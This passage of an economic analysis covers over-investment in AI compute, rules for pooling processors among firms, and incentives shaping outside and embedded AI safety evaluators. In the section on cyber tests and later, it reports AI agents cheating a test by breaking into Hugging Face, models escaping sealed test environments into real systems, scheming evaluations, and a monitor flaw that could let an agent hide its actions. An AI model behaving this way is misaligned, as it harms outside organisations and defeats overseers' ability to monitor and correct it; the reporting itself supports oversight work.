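Developers and cloud companies also build and reserve capacity years ahead because they fear falling behind. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models this as a contest in which a few winners take most of the revenue. Part of what a firm gains by investing more comes at its rivals' expense, so every firm invests more than is good for the industry or for society.

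A textbook contest, simpler than the model in the paper, shows why. Two firms divide a market worth 100 in proportion to what they invest. If each invests 5, each gets half the market and keeps 45 after costs. But if one firm invests 5, the other does better by investing about 17, which wins it 78 percent of the market and leaves it with about 60. In the only equilibrium where both invest, each invests 25 and keeps 25.

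Over-investment of this kind fails the assurance test because a firm that knows its rival will hold back has even more to gain by investing heavily, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about each other's plans would therefore not stop firms from over-investing, but it might persuade the five firms with idle clusters to hand them back.

Investment in AI is estimated at about 1.5 times the efficient level, based on the paper's model, which was calibrated with company accounts and disclosed deals. The estimate rises to around three times the efficient level where demand responds less to price. These figures depend on the assumption that a few firms will win most of the market, which nobody can yet check.

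In the model, the rush to commit early also makes a bust more likely. Firms borrow and build before they know how productive the technology will be, and only a strong outcome can sustain the boom. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised chips at the same time, which lowers prices and adds to their losses. Early commitments can therefore contribute to a shortage while everyone is reserving capacity and to a glut later, when some of it proves unnecessary.

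Financing ties can spread one firm's failure to others. AI companies often invest in each other or guarantee each other's contracts. For example, a chip maker may fund a customer that then buys its chips. If the customer fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and future sales, and a lender that counted on the chip maker's support may lose money too. The paper's network analysis finds that such failures spread more easily when a few large firms are at the centre of these deals.

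SpaceX has a similar problem. Musk said in October that the company had secured $40 billion in debt to buy chips and expand its data centres, according to Asianet Newsable. Yet its two big tenants can cancel at 90 days' notice once their initial terms end. If one left, the other's rent would probably fall, so it is more plausible that lenders, rather than tenants, would withdraw because they expected others to. This is an inference from the banking models, and no such withdrawal has come to light.

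Nvidia has offered some cloud companies protection against losing their tenants. In July 2026 it introduced contracts under which it commits to rent capacity in newly built data centres and guarantees the companies a minimum revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash*. By late August its commitments came to $36 billion. Lenders to these data centres have less reason to worry about tenants leaving. But the guarantee may be weakest when lenders need it most, because a collapse in demand for AI would cut Nvidia's chip sales and trigger many of its guarantees at once.

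The terms of these contracts are in dispute. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August that Nvidia had told some cloud companies to rent only to customers it approved, which some of the companies resented. The newspaper said Nvidia had put certain deals on hold, partly because its staff feared an antitrust investigation. Nvidia denied having paused the programme and said it "continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware points out that the newspaper had reported a pause in some deals, not the end of the programme, so the denial does not address whether those deals were paused.

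*The Pump Before the Dump* (josiahwaters, 2026), a personal newsletter post, says that Nvidia's November results put the commitments at $32 billion and made them conditional on the cloud companies securing finance. If that is right, a lender might refuse to lend without Nvidia's guarantee, which would not take effect until the loan was secured. Nvidia and the lender could avoid this deadlock by signing together, but a cloud company would still have no support from Nvidia if no lender came forward.

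Nvidia may also limit whom its partners can serve for political reasons. The *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud partners around the world to provide at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia's sales teams reportedly gave the instruction verbally and exempted existing leases, and the company has neither confirmed nor denied it. Some data centres in South-East Asia may have to reduce supply because they can't find enough non-Chinese customers. Chinese tenants would then lose capacity because of pressure from Washington and Nvidia's rules, regardless of how they expected one another to act.

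## Rules that make it worthwhile to pool computing capacity

A company that hoards idle processors might lend them out if it could count on getting them back. Several companies could arrange this by pooling their processors and agreeing on a rule for dividing them up in each period. Computer scientists have studied such rules in detail, often for teams inside a single company. AI developers can withdraw their machines from a pool more easily than those teams can, so the results apply to developers only by inference.

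### A pool with two members

Suppose A and B each own four processors and pool them for two periods. A can use two processors in the first period and six in the second, while B can use six in both. Only the members know their own needs, so the pool has to rely on what they report. A good rule would have four properties:

- It is efficient, meaning that no processor stands idle while a member could use it.
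- It has the sharing incentive, meaning that a member that reports honestly never ends up with less useful capacity in total than it would have had alone.
- It makes truthful reporting safe, because no member can gain by misstating its needs.
- It repays loans, so a member that lent processors has priority when it needs them back.

The simplest rule divides the processors equally among the members in each period and gives the other members whatever one can't use. Another rule compensates a member for the processors it lent.

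| | A gets | B gets | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pool | 2, then 4 | 4, then 4 | 6 and 8 |
| Equal sharing in each period | 2, then 4 | 6, then 4 | 6 and 10 |
| Repayment of A's loan | 2, then 6 | 6, then 2 | 8 and 8 |

Under equal sharing, B borrows A's two idle processors in the first period, but A gets only its own four in the second, when it needs six. A gets exactly what it would have had alone, so the rule still satisfies the sharing incentive, which requires only that no member be worse off for joining. But A has no reason to stay, and any expense or work that membership requires, such as adapting its software to the pool, is a reason to leave.

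Repayment raises A's total to 8 and lowers B's to 8, the same as B would have had without pooling. Pooling puts two otherwise idle processors to use for one period. Equal sharing gives the whole gain to B, the borrower, while repayment gives it to A, the lender. B therefore gains from repayment only if it will sometimes be the lender.

### Sharing with and without a memory

Equal sharing in each period is a case of static max-min fairness, which makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, without giving any member more than it can use. If members own different amounts, each allocation is measured relative to what the member owns. The rule is efficient, makes truthful reporting safe and has the sharing incentive, but it does not account for earlier loans.

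The resulting inequality can be large. *Credit Fairness* (Zahedi and Freeman, 2026) describes three members that own one processor each. Two of them need two processors in each of three periods, and the third needs none in the first two periods and six in the last. Each member needs six in total, but static max-min fairness gives the first two members 4 each and the third only 1. *Karma* (Vuppalapati, Fikioris and colleagues, 2023) proves that the gap can widen roughly in proportion to the number of members.

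Dynamic max-min fairness is meant to fix this by equalising the members' running totals. In the example with A and B, it gives A six processors in the second period, just as repayment does. However, it can leave a member worse off than it would have been alone. Suppose A needs four processors in both periods, while B needs none and then eight. In the first period, A uses its own four and B's stand idle. The running totals are then 4 and 0, so in the second period the rule gives B six and A two. Over the two periods A gets a total of 6 instead of the 8 it would have had alone, even though it never borrowed anything.

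### Karma

Vuppalapati and colleagues designed Karma, a system that uses credits to track loans. It guarantees each member a fixed fraction of its own processors in every period. The rest go into a common pool, along with any guaranteed processors that their owners don't need.

A member spends one credit for each processor it takes from the pool and earns one when another member borrows a guaranteed processor it has given up. Each member also receives free credits every period to compensate for the processors it isn't guaranteed. When processors are scarce, they go to the members with the most credits.

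The guaranteed fraction determines how fully the system repays loans. If the fraction is one half, A gets six processors in the second period of the original example. If it is three-quarters, A gets five and B gets three, so their totals over the two periods are seven and nine, and both do better than they would alone. If the fraction is 1, B keeps all four of its own processors, so A gets only four and can't use the credits it earned by lending.

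Vuppalapati and colleagues proved their main results for a guaranteed fraction of zero, where Karma is the same as dynamic max-min fairness. In that case, Karma is efficient and makes the smallest running total as large as possible given past allocations. A member never gains by overstating its needs. Understating them can raise its total by at most half, and only if it knows everyone's future needs. If it guesses wrong, its total can shrink by a factor of (*n* + 2)/2 in a pool of *n* members, which is 3.5 for five members.

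They also analyzed records of computing demand from Google and from Snowflake, a cloud database company. For 40 to 70 percent of users, the standard deviation of demand was at least half the average. In tests on production workloads, Karma matched the average performance of periodic max-min fairness and reduced the performance gap between users by a factor of up to about 2.4.

### Credit fairness and LendRecoup

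A credit system can still treat lenders badly, so Zahedi and Freeman set out what a fair one must do. They call a rule credit fair if it is possible to keep a ledger of credits, starting at zero for everyone, that meets five conditions:

1. A member that uses fewer processors than it owns can't lose credits, and it can't gain more than the difference. A member that uses more than it owns can't gain credits, and it can't lose more than the difference.
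2. If the other members together use more processors than they own, a member gains at least one credit for each extra processor.
3. The total number of credits never grows.
4. A member gets as many processors as it needs, up to the number it owns minus any debt.
5. No member gets more than it owns plus its credits, or minus its debt, while another member with unmet needs gets less than its own such amount.

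These conditions determine the allocation in the original example. After the first period, A has two credits and B owes two. B is therefore entitled to only two processors in the second period, and under the fifth condition, it can't receive a third processor while A has fewer than six. An efficient rule that is credit fair must repay A in full, so it can't split the gain as Karma does with a guarantee of three-quarters.

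Zahedi and Freeman prove that any rule that is both efficient and credit fair has the sharing incentive. The useful capacity a member has received so far, plus its credit balance, is always at least what it would have had alone. A member can receive less in a period than it would have had alone only if it was in debt, and its balance after that period is still at most zero. The capacity it has received so far must therefore be at least what it would have had alone.

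Their own rule, LendRecoup, first meets each member's needs up to the number of processors it owns plus its credits or minus its debt. If there aren't enough processors for that, members share them in proportion to what they own, up to those limits. Leftover processors go to members that still need more, starting with those that have received the least relative to what they own. Members earn credits only for processors that others borrow, so B earns nothing for leaving its four processors idle in the second example.

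The totals for A and B show how the rules differ:

| | Original example | A needs 4, 4 and B needs 0, 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No pool | 6 and 8 | 8 and 4 |
| Static max-min fairness | 6 and 10 | 8 and 4 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 8 and 8 | 6 and 6 |
| Karma, half guaranteed | 8 and 8 | 6 and 6 |
| Karma, three-quarters guaranteed | 7 and 9 | 7 and 5 |
| Karma, all guaranteed | 6 and 10 | 8 and 4 |
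| LendRecoup | 8 and 8 | 8 and 4 |

LendRecoup is the only rule here that repays A in the first example and leaves A no worse off in the second than it would be alone.

The drawback is that members can sometimes gain by lying. Zahedi and Freeman prove that no rule that treats all members alike can be efficient and credit fair while also preventing members from gaining by lying. In their proof, three members each own one processor, and one member needs a processor in the first of five periods but pretends not to. It loses one unit of useful capacity and earns a credit, which gets it an extra half unit in the second period. Because the borrower is left in debt, the lying member also gets another full unit in the fifth period. Its total useful capacity rises from 4 to 4.5 units.

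LendRecoup guarantees that no member can increase its useful capacity in the current period by misreporting. This is weaker than full truthfulness, but to plan a lie that gains capacity in a later period, a member would have to know what everyone will need then, and a developer is unlikely to know its rivals' needs months ahead.

Zahedi and Freeman compared the rules using May 2011 records from a Google cluster. They simulated 50 members over 500 periods of 15 minutes, with each member owning as many processors as it needed on average, and repeated the simulation 50 times.

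| | Members worse off than alone | Worst-off member's capacity, relative to having no pool | Lowest capacity per processor owned, relative to the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static max-min fairness | 0% | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Dynamic max-min fairness | 35.8% | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| Karma, half guaranteed | 36.5% | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| LendRecoup | 0% | 1.00 | 0.26 |

All four rules produced the same total useful capacity and differed only in who received it. More than a third of members lost something under dynamic max-min fairness and Karma, but even the worst-off lost only about 4 percent on average. A loss that small might not make a company leave, but the company would have little benefit to offset the other drawbacks of membership.

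The models also assume that each additional processor is equally useful until a member's needs are met. But a large training run may need all its chips at once. If A's second job needs at least six processors, four are useless to it, and the totals greatly understate the importance of repayment. B has the same problem, though, if its job also needs six and it gets only two.

### When the chips differ

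Most clusters contain more than one kind of resource. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* (Fikioris, Agarwal and Tardos, 2021) found that members have much less reason to misreport when they share one resource than when they share even two. Chips of different generations raise a related difficulty, because some software gains far more from a fast chip than other software does.

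Mo, Xu and Lau (2024), in *Optimal Resource Efficiency with Fairness in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters*, studied rules under which members report how much faster their software runs on newer chips. They aimed for the highest total training speed, a stricter standard than leaving no chip idle.

They proved that no rule can combine truthful reporting and the sharing incentive with the highest total that the sharing incentive allows. The same holds if the sharing incentive is replaced by envy-freeness, which means that no member would prefer another's allocation to its own.

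Suppose A and B share one slow chip and one fast chip. A's software runs twice as fast on the fast chip as on the slow one, and B's runs five times as fast. With half of each chip, A would have a training speed of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, and B would have 0.5 + 2.5 = 3. To get the most from the cluster, the rule should give B as much of the fast chip as possible without leaving A below 1.5. So A gets the whole slow chip and a quarter of the fast one, and B gets the other three-quarters, for a speed of 3.75.

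A can now gain by claiming a speed-up of 4. Half of each chip would then seem worth 2.5 to A, so the rule has to give A 37.5 percent of the fast chip. A's true speed rises from 1.5 to 1.75, but the total falls from 5.25 to 4.875.

The proof generalises this example. A rule that maximises the total gives the member with the smallest speed-up just enough fast chips to meet its fairness requirement. The allocation that sets this requirement, whether an equal share or another member's allocation, contains more fast chips than the member's own. If the member exaggerates its speed-up, that allocation appears to gain more value than its own, so the rule has to give the member more fast chips to meet the requirement.

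Mo and colleagues therefore built a system with two versions. The cooperative version assumes that members report honestly, and it provides both the sharing incentive and envy-freeness. In tests on 24 chips of three types, it raised total training speed by up to 32 percent compared with two earlier systems, partly because it placed jobs better. The other version protects against exaggeration by giving every member the same training speed, measured relative to the slow chip. When one of four members exaggerated its speed-up, its own speed fell, and so did the total, by about 10 percent.

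The second version has a serious flaw for a voluntary pool, because a member can do better by leaving. In the example with two chips, A and B would each get a speed of about 2.14, but B would get 3 with half of each chip. The second version also protects only against members exaggerating their speed-ups. If B reported a speed-up of 3 instead of 5, it would get 60 percent of the fast chip instead of about 43 percent, and its true speed would rise to 3. Members could probably understate their speed-ups fairly easily, because they choose the job that the system uses to measure them.

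Bidding makes it unnecessary to ask members about speed-ups. Feldman, Lai and Zhang's *A Price-Anticipating Resource Allocation Mechanism for Distributed Shared Clusters* gives each member a fixed budget to divide into bids on the machines, and each member receives a share of a machine in proportion to its bid. In simulations, the members obtained at least 90 percent of the highest possible total value, but the guaranteed minimum is much lower and falls as the number of members grows.

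### What a credit is worth if the pool may close

Repayment can make membership worthwhile only if the pool lasts long enough to repay. In the original example, A lends two processors in the first period and gets two extra in the second if the pool survives. If A thinks the chance of survival is *s*, its credits are worth 2*s* processors on average. A loses nothing by lending, because its processors would have been idle. But if membership costs as much as 1.5 processors for one period, joining is worthwhile only if *s* is at least 0.75. If *s* is lower, A stays out even though the rule entitles it to full repayment.

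B, by contrast, enters the second period in debt, so it gets two processors if it stays but four if it leaves with its own machines. Leaving raises its total from 8 to 10. The sharing incentive doesn't prevent this, because it compares staying throughout with never having joined, not with borrowing and then leaving. If the second period is certain to be the last, B does best to leave even if it is sure that A would stay, so its departure fails the assurance test for a self-fulfilling withdrawal and is closer to the prisoner's dilemma.

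In a pool with no fixed end, B also has future benefits to lose. Suppose repaying costs it two processors now, membership is worth half a processor to it in each later period, and a member that defaults can never return. If the chance that the pool survives from one period to the next is *δ*, B can expect *δ*/(1 − *δ*) later periods. It repays if

0.5*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 2,

which means that *δ* must be at least 0.8.

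If members that have borrowed capacity expect the others to leave, each has a reason to leave before repaying, and their departure closes the pool. This expectation can be self-fulfilling, so an assurance that the others will stay could keep them in. Closure would also wipe out the credits of members that had lent capacity, unless somebody had promised to settle them. Companies that expected this would be less willing to lend and might go back to hoarding.

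Lenders may also compete to use their credits first. Suppose A, B and C each own four processors, and B uses all 12 in a period when the others need none. B now owes eight but can repay only four in any one period. In the next period, A needs eight processors and C needs four, though C expects to need eight in the period after that. LendRecoup gives A eight and C four, which repays A in full but leaves C still owed four. If C fears that the pool will close, it has a reason to bring forward work that could have waited. If it brought forward enough to need eight processors, C and A would get six each. Like the Diamond–Dybvig bank, and unlike the testing service, the pool then has a queue in which lenders can gain by claiming early.

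Karma's procedure for members that join and leave doesn't solve this problem. A newcomer starts with the average number of credits. When a member leaves, the others keep their credits, and either their shares of the pool grow or the pool shrinks. The procedure doesn't compensate departing lenders or collect what departing debtors owe. Vuppalapati and colleagues designed the system mainly for long-running services within one organisation, where a team that owes processors can't easily leave with its share.

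In a separate bidding scheme, also called karma, members bid credits for a resource and everyone shares the winner's payment. Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma* that this scheme suits allocations that repeat indefinitely. If members instead receive a fixed budget to spend by a certain date, their best strategy depends on how much time is left.

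American food banks use a similar system to bid for donations, and it has increased participation. Elokda and colleagues also tested their scheme on 400 people recruited online, who competed for a resource in randomly matched pairs over 50 rounds. About 90 percent did better than they would have under random allocation, although many bid too much when their need was low. No player had to worry that the others would shut the scheme down early, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would lend if they expected that.

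Members have less reason for such fears under static max-min fairness because it creates no credits or debts. In every period, each member gets at least as much useful capacity as it would have alone, so nobody gains by borrowing and then leaving, and nobody loses a claim if the pool closes. But a member like A has no reason to join.

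## How support for outside evaluators and shared safety tools can unravel

A developer that supports an outside evaluator gives it money, staff time and access to models, and may get back a report that embarrasses the developer. The evaluator can't repay the developer the way a pool of processors can, by keeping a ledger and repaying members that lend to it. Whether support is worthwhile depends on the value of the tests, which depends partly on how many other developers take part.

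### Why developers share evaluators

Andrew Freedman, whose non-profit Fathom promotes independent checks on AI companies, estimates in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that only a few dozen organisations worldwide evaluate AI systems. New ones are hard to staff. Robin Bloomfield, a safety consultant who has worked on nuclear plants, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the AI companies during their careers.

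Much of an evaluator's cost is fixed. The evaluator has to write tests, secure its computers and train its staff before it examines any model, so a second client costs much less to serve than the first.

Evaluators also learn more from their tests when they have access to several developers' models. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, the evaluator tested Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July for sabotage and scheming (a model pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate). It did not find evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it used as a baseline. Without those models for comparison, the result would mean little. An evaluator that tests five developers' models can compare ten pairs of developers, but only six if one developer leaves.

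### What one departure does to the rest

Suppose, using invented numbers, that five developers split an evaluator's yearly cost of 60 equally. The evaluator's tests are worth 30, 26, 22, 19 and 17 to them, and in-house tests are again worth 5 to each. Unlike in the earlier example, the fee for each remaining developer rises when one leaves.

| Developers still paying | Fee for each | Paying is worthwhile if the tests are worth at least |
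|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 15 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 30 | 35 |
| 1 | 60 | 65 |

All five developers are willing to pay 12. Suppose the one that values the tests at 30 leaves after a security breach. The fee rises to 15, which is too much for two of the remaining developers. When they leave, the fee doubles to 30 and the last two leave as well. Each of these four left because its bill rose, and none had to fear what the others might do. But a developer that foresees the higher bills has a reason to leave before they arrive, which can turn the withdrawal into a run.

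The four remaining developers would have done better to keep the evaluator. Its tests are worth a total of 84 to them, which leaves 24 after costs, compared with 20 from in-house tests. Fees of 20, 16, 13 and 11 would cover the cost and leave each developer with 6, one more than it would get from in-house tests. However, if fees depend on how much each developer values the tests, each has a reason to understate that value.

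Rising bills can drive clients away one after another only if an evaluator charges them. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or free use of its models, but some decline, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). METR accepts free computing but takes no money from AI companies or their employees, NPR reports. If a developer stopped working with METR, METR would therefore lose access to its models but no income. METR's donors might then give less, since METR would have less to offer them if it couldn't examine the most important models. They might also leave because they expect other donors to leave, which would be a run on METR's funding.

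A developer that drops an evaluator may look as if it has something to hide, which discourages others from doing the same. But if it says the evaluator leaked its secrets, the evaluator's other clients have a reason to leave too. If an evaluator seems too lenient, outsiders stop trusting its reports on every client.

### Cyber tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, developers had good reason to worry about cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while trying to cheat on one of these tests. Claude models escaped from test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into outside organisations' real systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anadolu Agency reported that three organisations were affected.

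Several of the tests that reached real systems had run through the same partner, the security company Irregular. A shared partner saves developers the cost of building their own tests, but it can repeat the same mistake for several clients.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped its external cyber evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic later resumed them. The halt passes the viability test for a self-fulfilling withdrawal, since Anthropic evidently still thought the evaluations worth having. It fails the other two tests because Anthropic was responding to a failure to contain the models, and a promise that other developers would keep using outside testers would not have made the test environments safer.

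The halt came a week after Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems, so another developer's accident may have prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, which had a similar fault.

The incidents increased the demand for outside evaluators. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR then began to investigate Anthropic's incidents. By September, both companies were promising evaluators more access than ever before.

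### The September pledges

Until recently, evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can also do damage while only the company's staff are using it, and the risk depends heavily on how well the company monitors it.

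Even tests of finished models were often rushed. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to examine OpenAI's Astra model in five working days and got four. Under the evaluators' own standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of expert work, but it could not properly check the final version that OpenAI said was secure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

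An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and has continuing access to its staff, models and systems, which could avoid some of these problems. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to bring in such evaluators and said they should be free to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Both men also discussed slowing AI development, but that is a separate promise with different incentives.

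Altman's quick reply suggests that developers may have more reason to open up when their rivals do. A developer that is the only one to let in evaluators risks looking worse than rivals whose faults stay hidden. If several do it, readers can compare their evaluations, and a company that refuses stands out. But OpenAI was also under pressure after the attack on Hugging Face, so its decision may have had little to do with Anthropic's.

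Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Accenture also sells Anthropic's products to businesses through a joint group the two companies announced in December 2025. An evaluator has a reason to be lenient if its parent company earns money when its client succeeds. In an open letter, evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. They also asked for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, according to Reuters.

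A large consulting firm can survive losing one client, but a small non-profit that spent a year preparing to work inside Anthropic might not.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced four pilots in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details below come from the evaluators' announcements and from OpenAI's text as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Scale |
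|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers | Not stated |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run, with a review of monitoring still under discussion |
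| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 |

The pilots give these evaluators more access and freedom than they used to get. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work that covers training, testing and internal use. METR can set its own priorities within the run it examines. Transluce can read the reasoning that models write before they answer, and will see transcripts from earlier training and testing.

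The outside evaluators do not have the same access as OpenAI employees, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* calls its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more material, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's researchers can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has selected. OpenAI may also withhold material for security, technical or commercial reasons, but it agreed not to do so merely because the material is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

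Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the lack of access to Slack, where employees discuss their work. She said talking to employees helps evaluators find their blind spots, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says that each evaluator has different terms, and that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey it proposed in October. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

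The sharpest criticism came from three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation. They argued that the arrangements make it easy for the company to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why evaluators were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more. OpenAI had ostensibly dismissed the three for sharing information improperly in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi suggests that even if the dismissals were justified, they could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

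OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads outside assurance at OpenAI, said the company was opening some of its most sensitive research tools and models. OpenAI also says the pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

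The pilots fall short of Altman's pledge, as critics say, but that doesn't mean support for evaluators is collapsing. OpenAI gave outsiders access that it had not generally given them before. It would be more worrying if a developer narrowed an agreement after work had begun. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, perhaps so much that Apollo can't answer its main questions. EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and the claim needs better confirmation.

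### Who decides what evaluators publish

An evaluator's findings help other developers and the public only if the evaluator can publish them. In early October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Within days, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on.

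Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

The terms OpenAI has offered became looser over the year that separates the oldest agreements below from the newest:

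| Agreement | Control over publication | What evaluators may reveal about the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 | OpenAI must approve publications in writing | The contract's own terms are confidential |
| METR and Redwood's pilot, July–August 2026 | A broad public summary, from which OpenAI may remove sensitive details | They can't independently disclose what OpenAI removed |
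| Apollo's pilot, November 2026 | Apollo's own conclusions, but OpenAI may request removal of confidential evidence | How the removals affect the conclusions |
| Transluce's pilot, November 2026 | Transluce controls the report, but can't publish results on models used only inside OpenAI | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions in an important way |

The METR and Redwood pilot shows why publication matters to other developers. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each organization sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let an agent hide hundreds of its actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had fixed the flaws affecting the safeguards it was using, though the researchers had not checked the fixes.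 Other developers with similar monitors received only the broad summary.

Some secrecy is reasonable here, since a detailed description of an unfixed weakness would help attackers. But a developer can use the same secrecy rules to conceal a failure that should worry its customers. As a partial safeguard, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings. But the committee is part of the OpenAI group, so reporting to it can't replace publication.

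Apollo also can't publish anything it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo is allowed to say so, and readers would then know that evidence was missing but not what it was.

### A bar on working for two developers at once

The companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. One proposal in the October talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would protect a developer that shows an evaluator its training code, because even a scrupulous person can't forget a useful technique when they go to work for a competitor.

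How much the bar limits an evaluator depends on whether it applies to individual people or whole organisations. If it covers only individuals, a large evaluator can keep separate teams that share test methods but not confidential information. A small one may not have enough staff to do this. Waiting periods between jobs, which OpenAI's pilots include, would make it harder. For example, a specialist who spends four months inside one developer and must then wait six months before working inside a rival can be embedded for at most 40 percent of their time when alternating between companies.

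Barring whole organisations would prevent most sharing, because each developer would need its own embedded evaluator, with its own fixed costs. In the example with yearly costs of 60, no developer values the tests enough to pay for an evaluator alone. No evaluator could compare two developers from the inside, and each would lose all its embedded work if its only client left. METR, which has worked on incidents at both OpenAI and Anthropic, might have to choose between them.

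Such a bar could still make sense if leaks would otherwise persuade developers to admit nobody. It would then produce several separate, rather weak arrangements instead of none. The choice depends on how often embedded staff leak secrets and whether separate teams can prevent leaks. There is little public evidence about such a new practice.

Ownership can create the same worry as people changing jobs. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI. The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. But Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator. He also notes that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

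For some tests, technology can reduce the need for trust. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation in which Google could not see the evaluator's questions, and a shared benchmark, AILuminate, with reserve questions that can replace those already in use. These methods help keep developers from training their models to pass, so several developers can use the same test. They are less useful to an embedded evaluator that needs to interview staff or understand how a company responds to a dangerous finding.

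### How fear of losing access weakens evaluators

The threat of losing developers' support can harm an evaluator's work even if no developer withdraws it. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days on their Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI, but it took six days over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions, they had removed nothing important to their conclusions. However, they told readers that the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting and editing.

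This resembles a bank that pays depositors generously because it fears a run. METR and Redwood may have been right to protect their future access, since it could reveal more than a single harsher report would. But if many evaluators make the same judgement, their reports become less useful to the public and to other developers, who then have less reason to support outside evaluation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. Evaluators might get better terms by refusing poor ones together. Suppose two evaluators negotiate with one developer. If both insist on full access, the developer agrees, and the work is worth 10 to each. If both accept restricted access, it is worth 3 to each. If only one insists, it gets nothing, and the other gets 4 because it has less competition. With these invented payoffs,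 there is one equilibrium in which both insist and another in which both accept. An evaluator should insist if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the other will.

A common standard can provide that confidence. But suppose the only evaluator willing to accept got 12 instead of 4, for example because it won all the developer's future work. The game would then become a prisoner's dilemma, and that confidence would no longer help. Insisting also achieves nothing if the developer can run its own tests or hire someone else, as it can while outside evaluation is voluntary.

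AEF-1, a standard that members of the AI Evaluator Forum adopted voluntarily, relies mostly on disclosure. SecureBio reported that it had received less time than the standard recommends, but it still did the evaluation. Disclosure helps readers judge the result, but it doesn't give SecureBio the power to demand more time.

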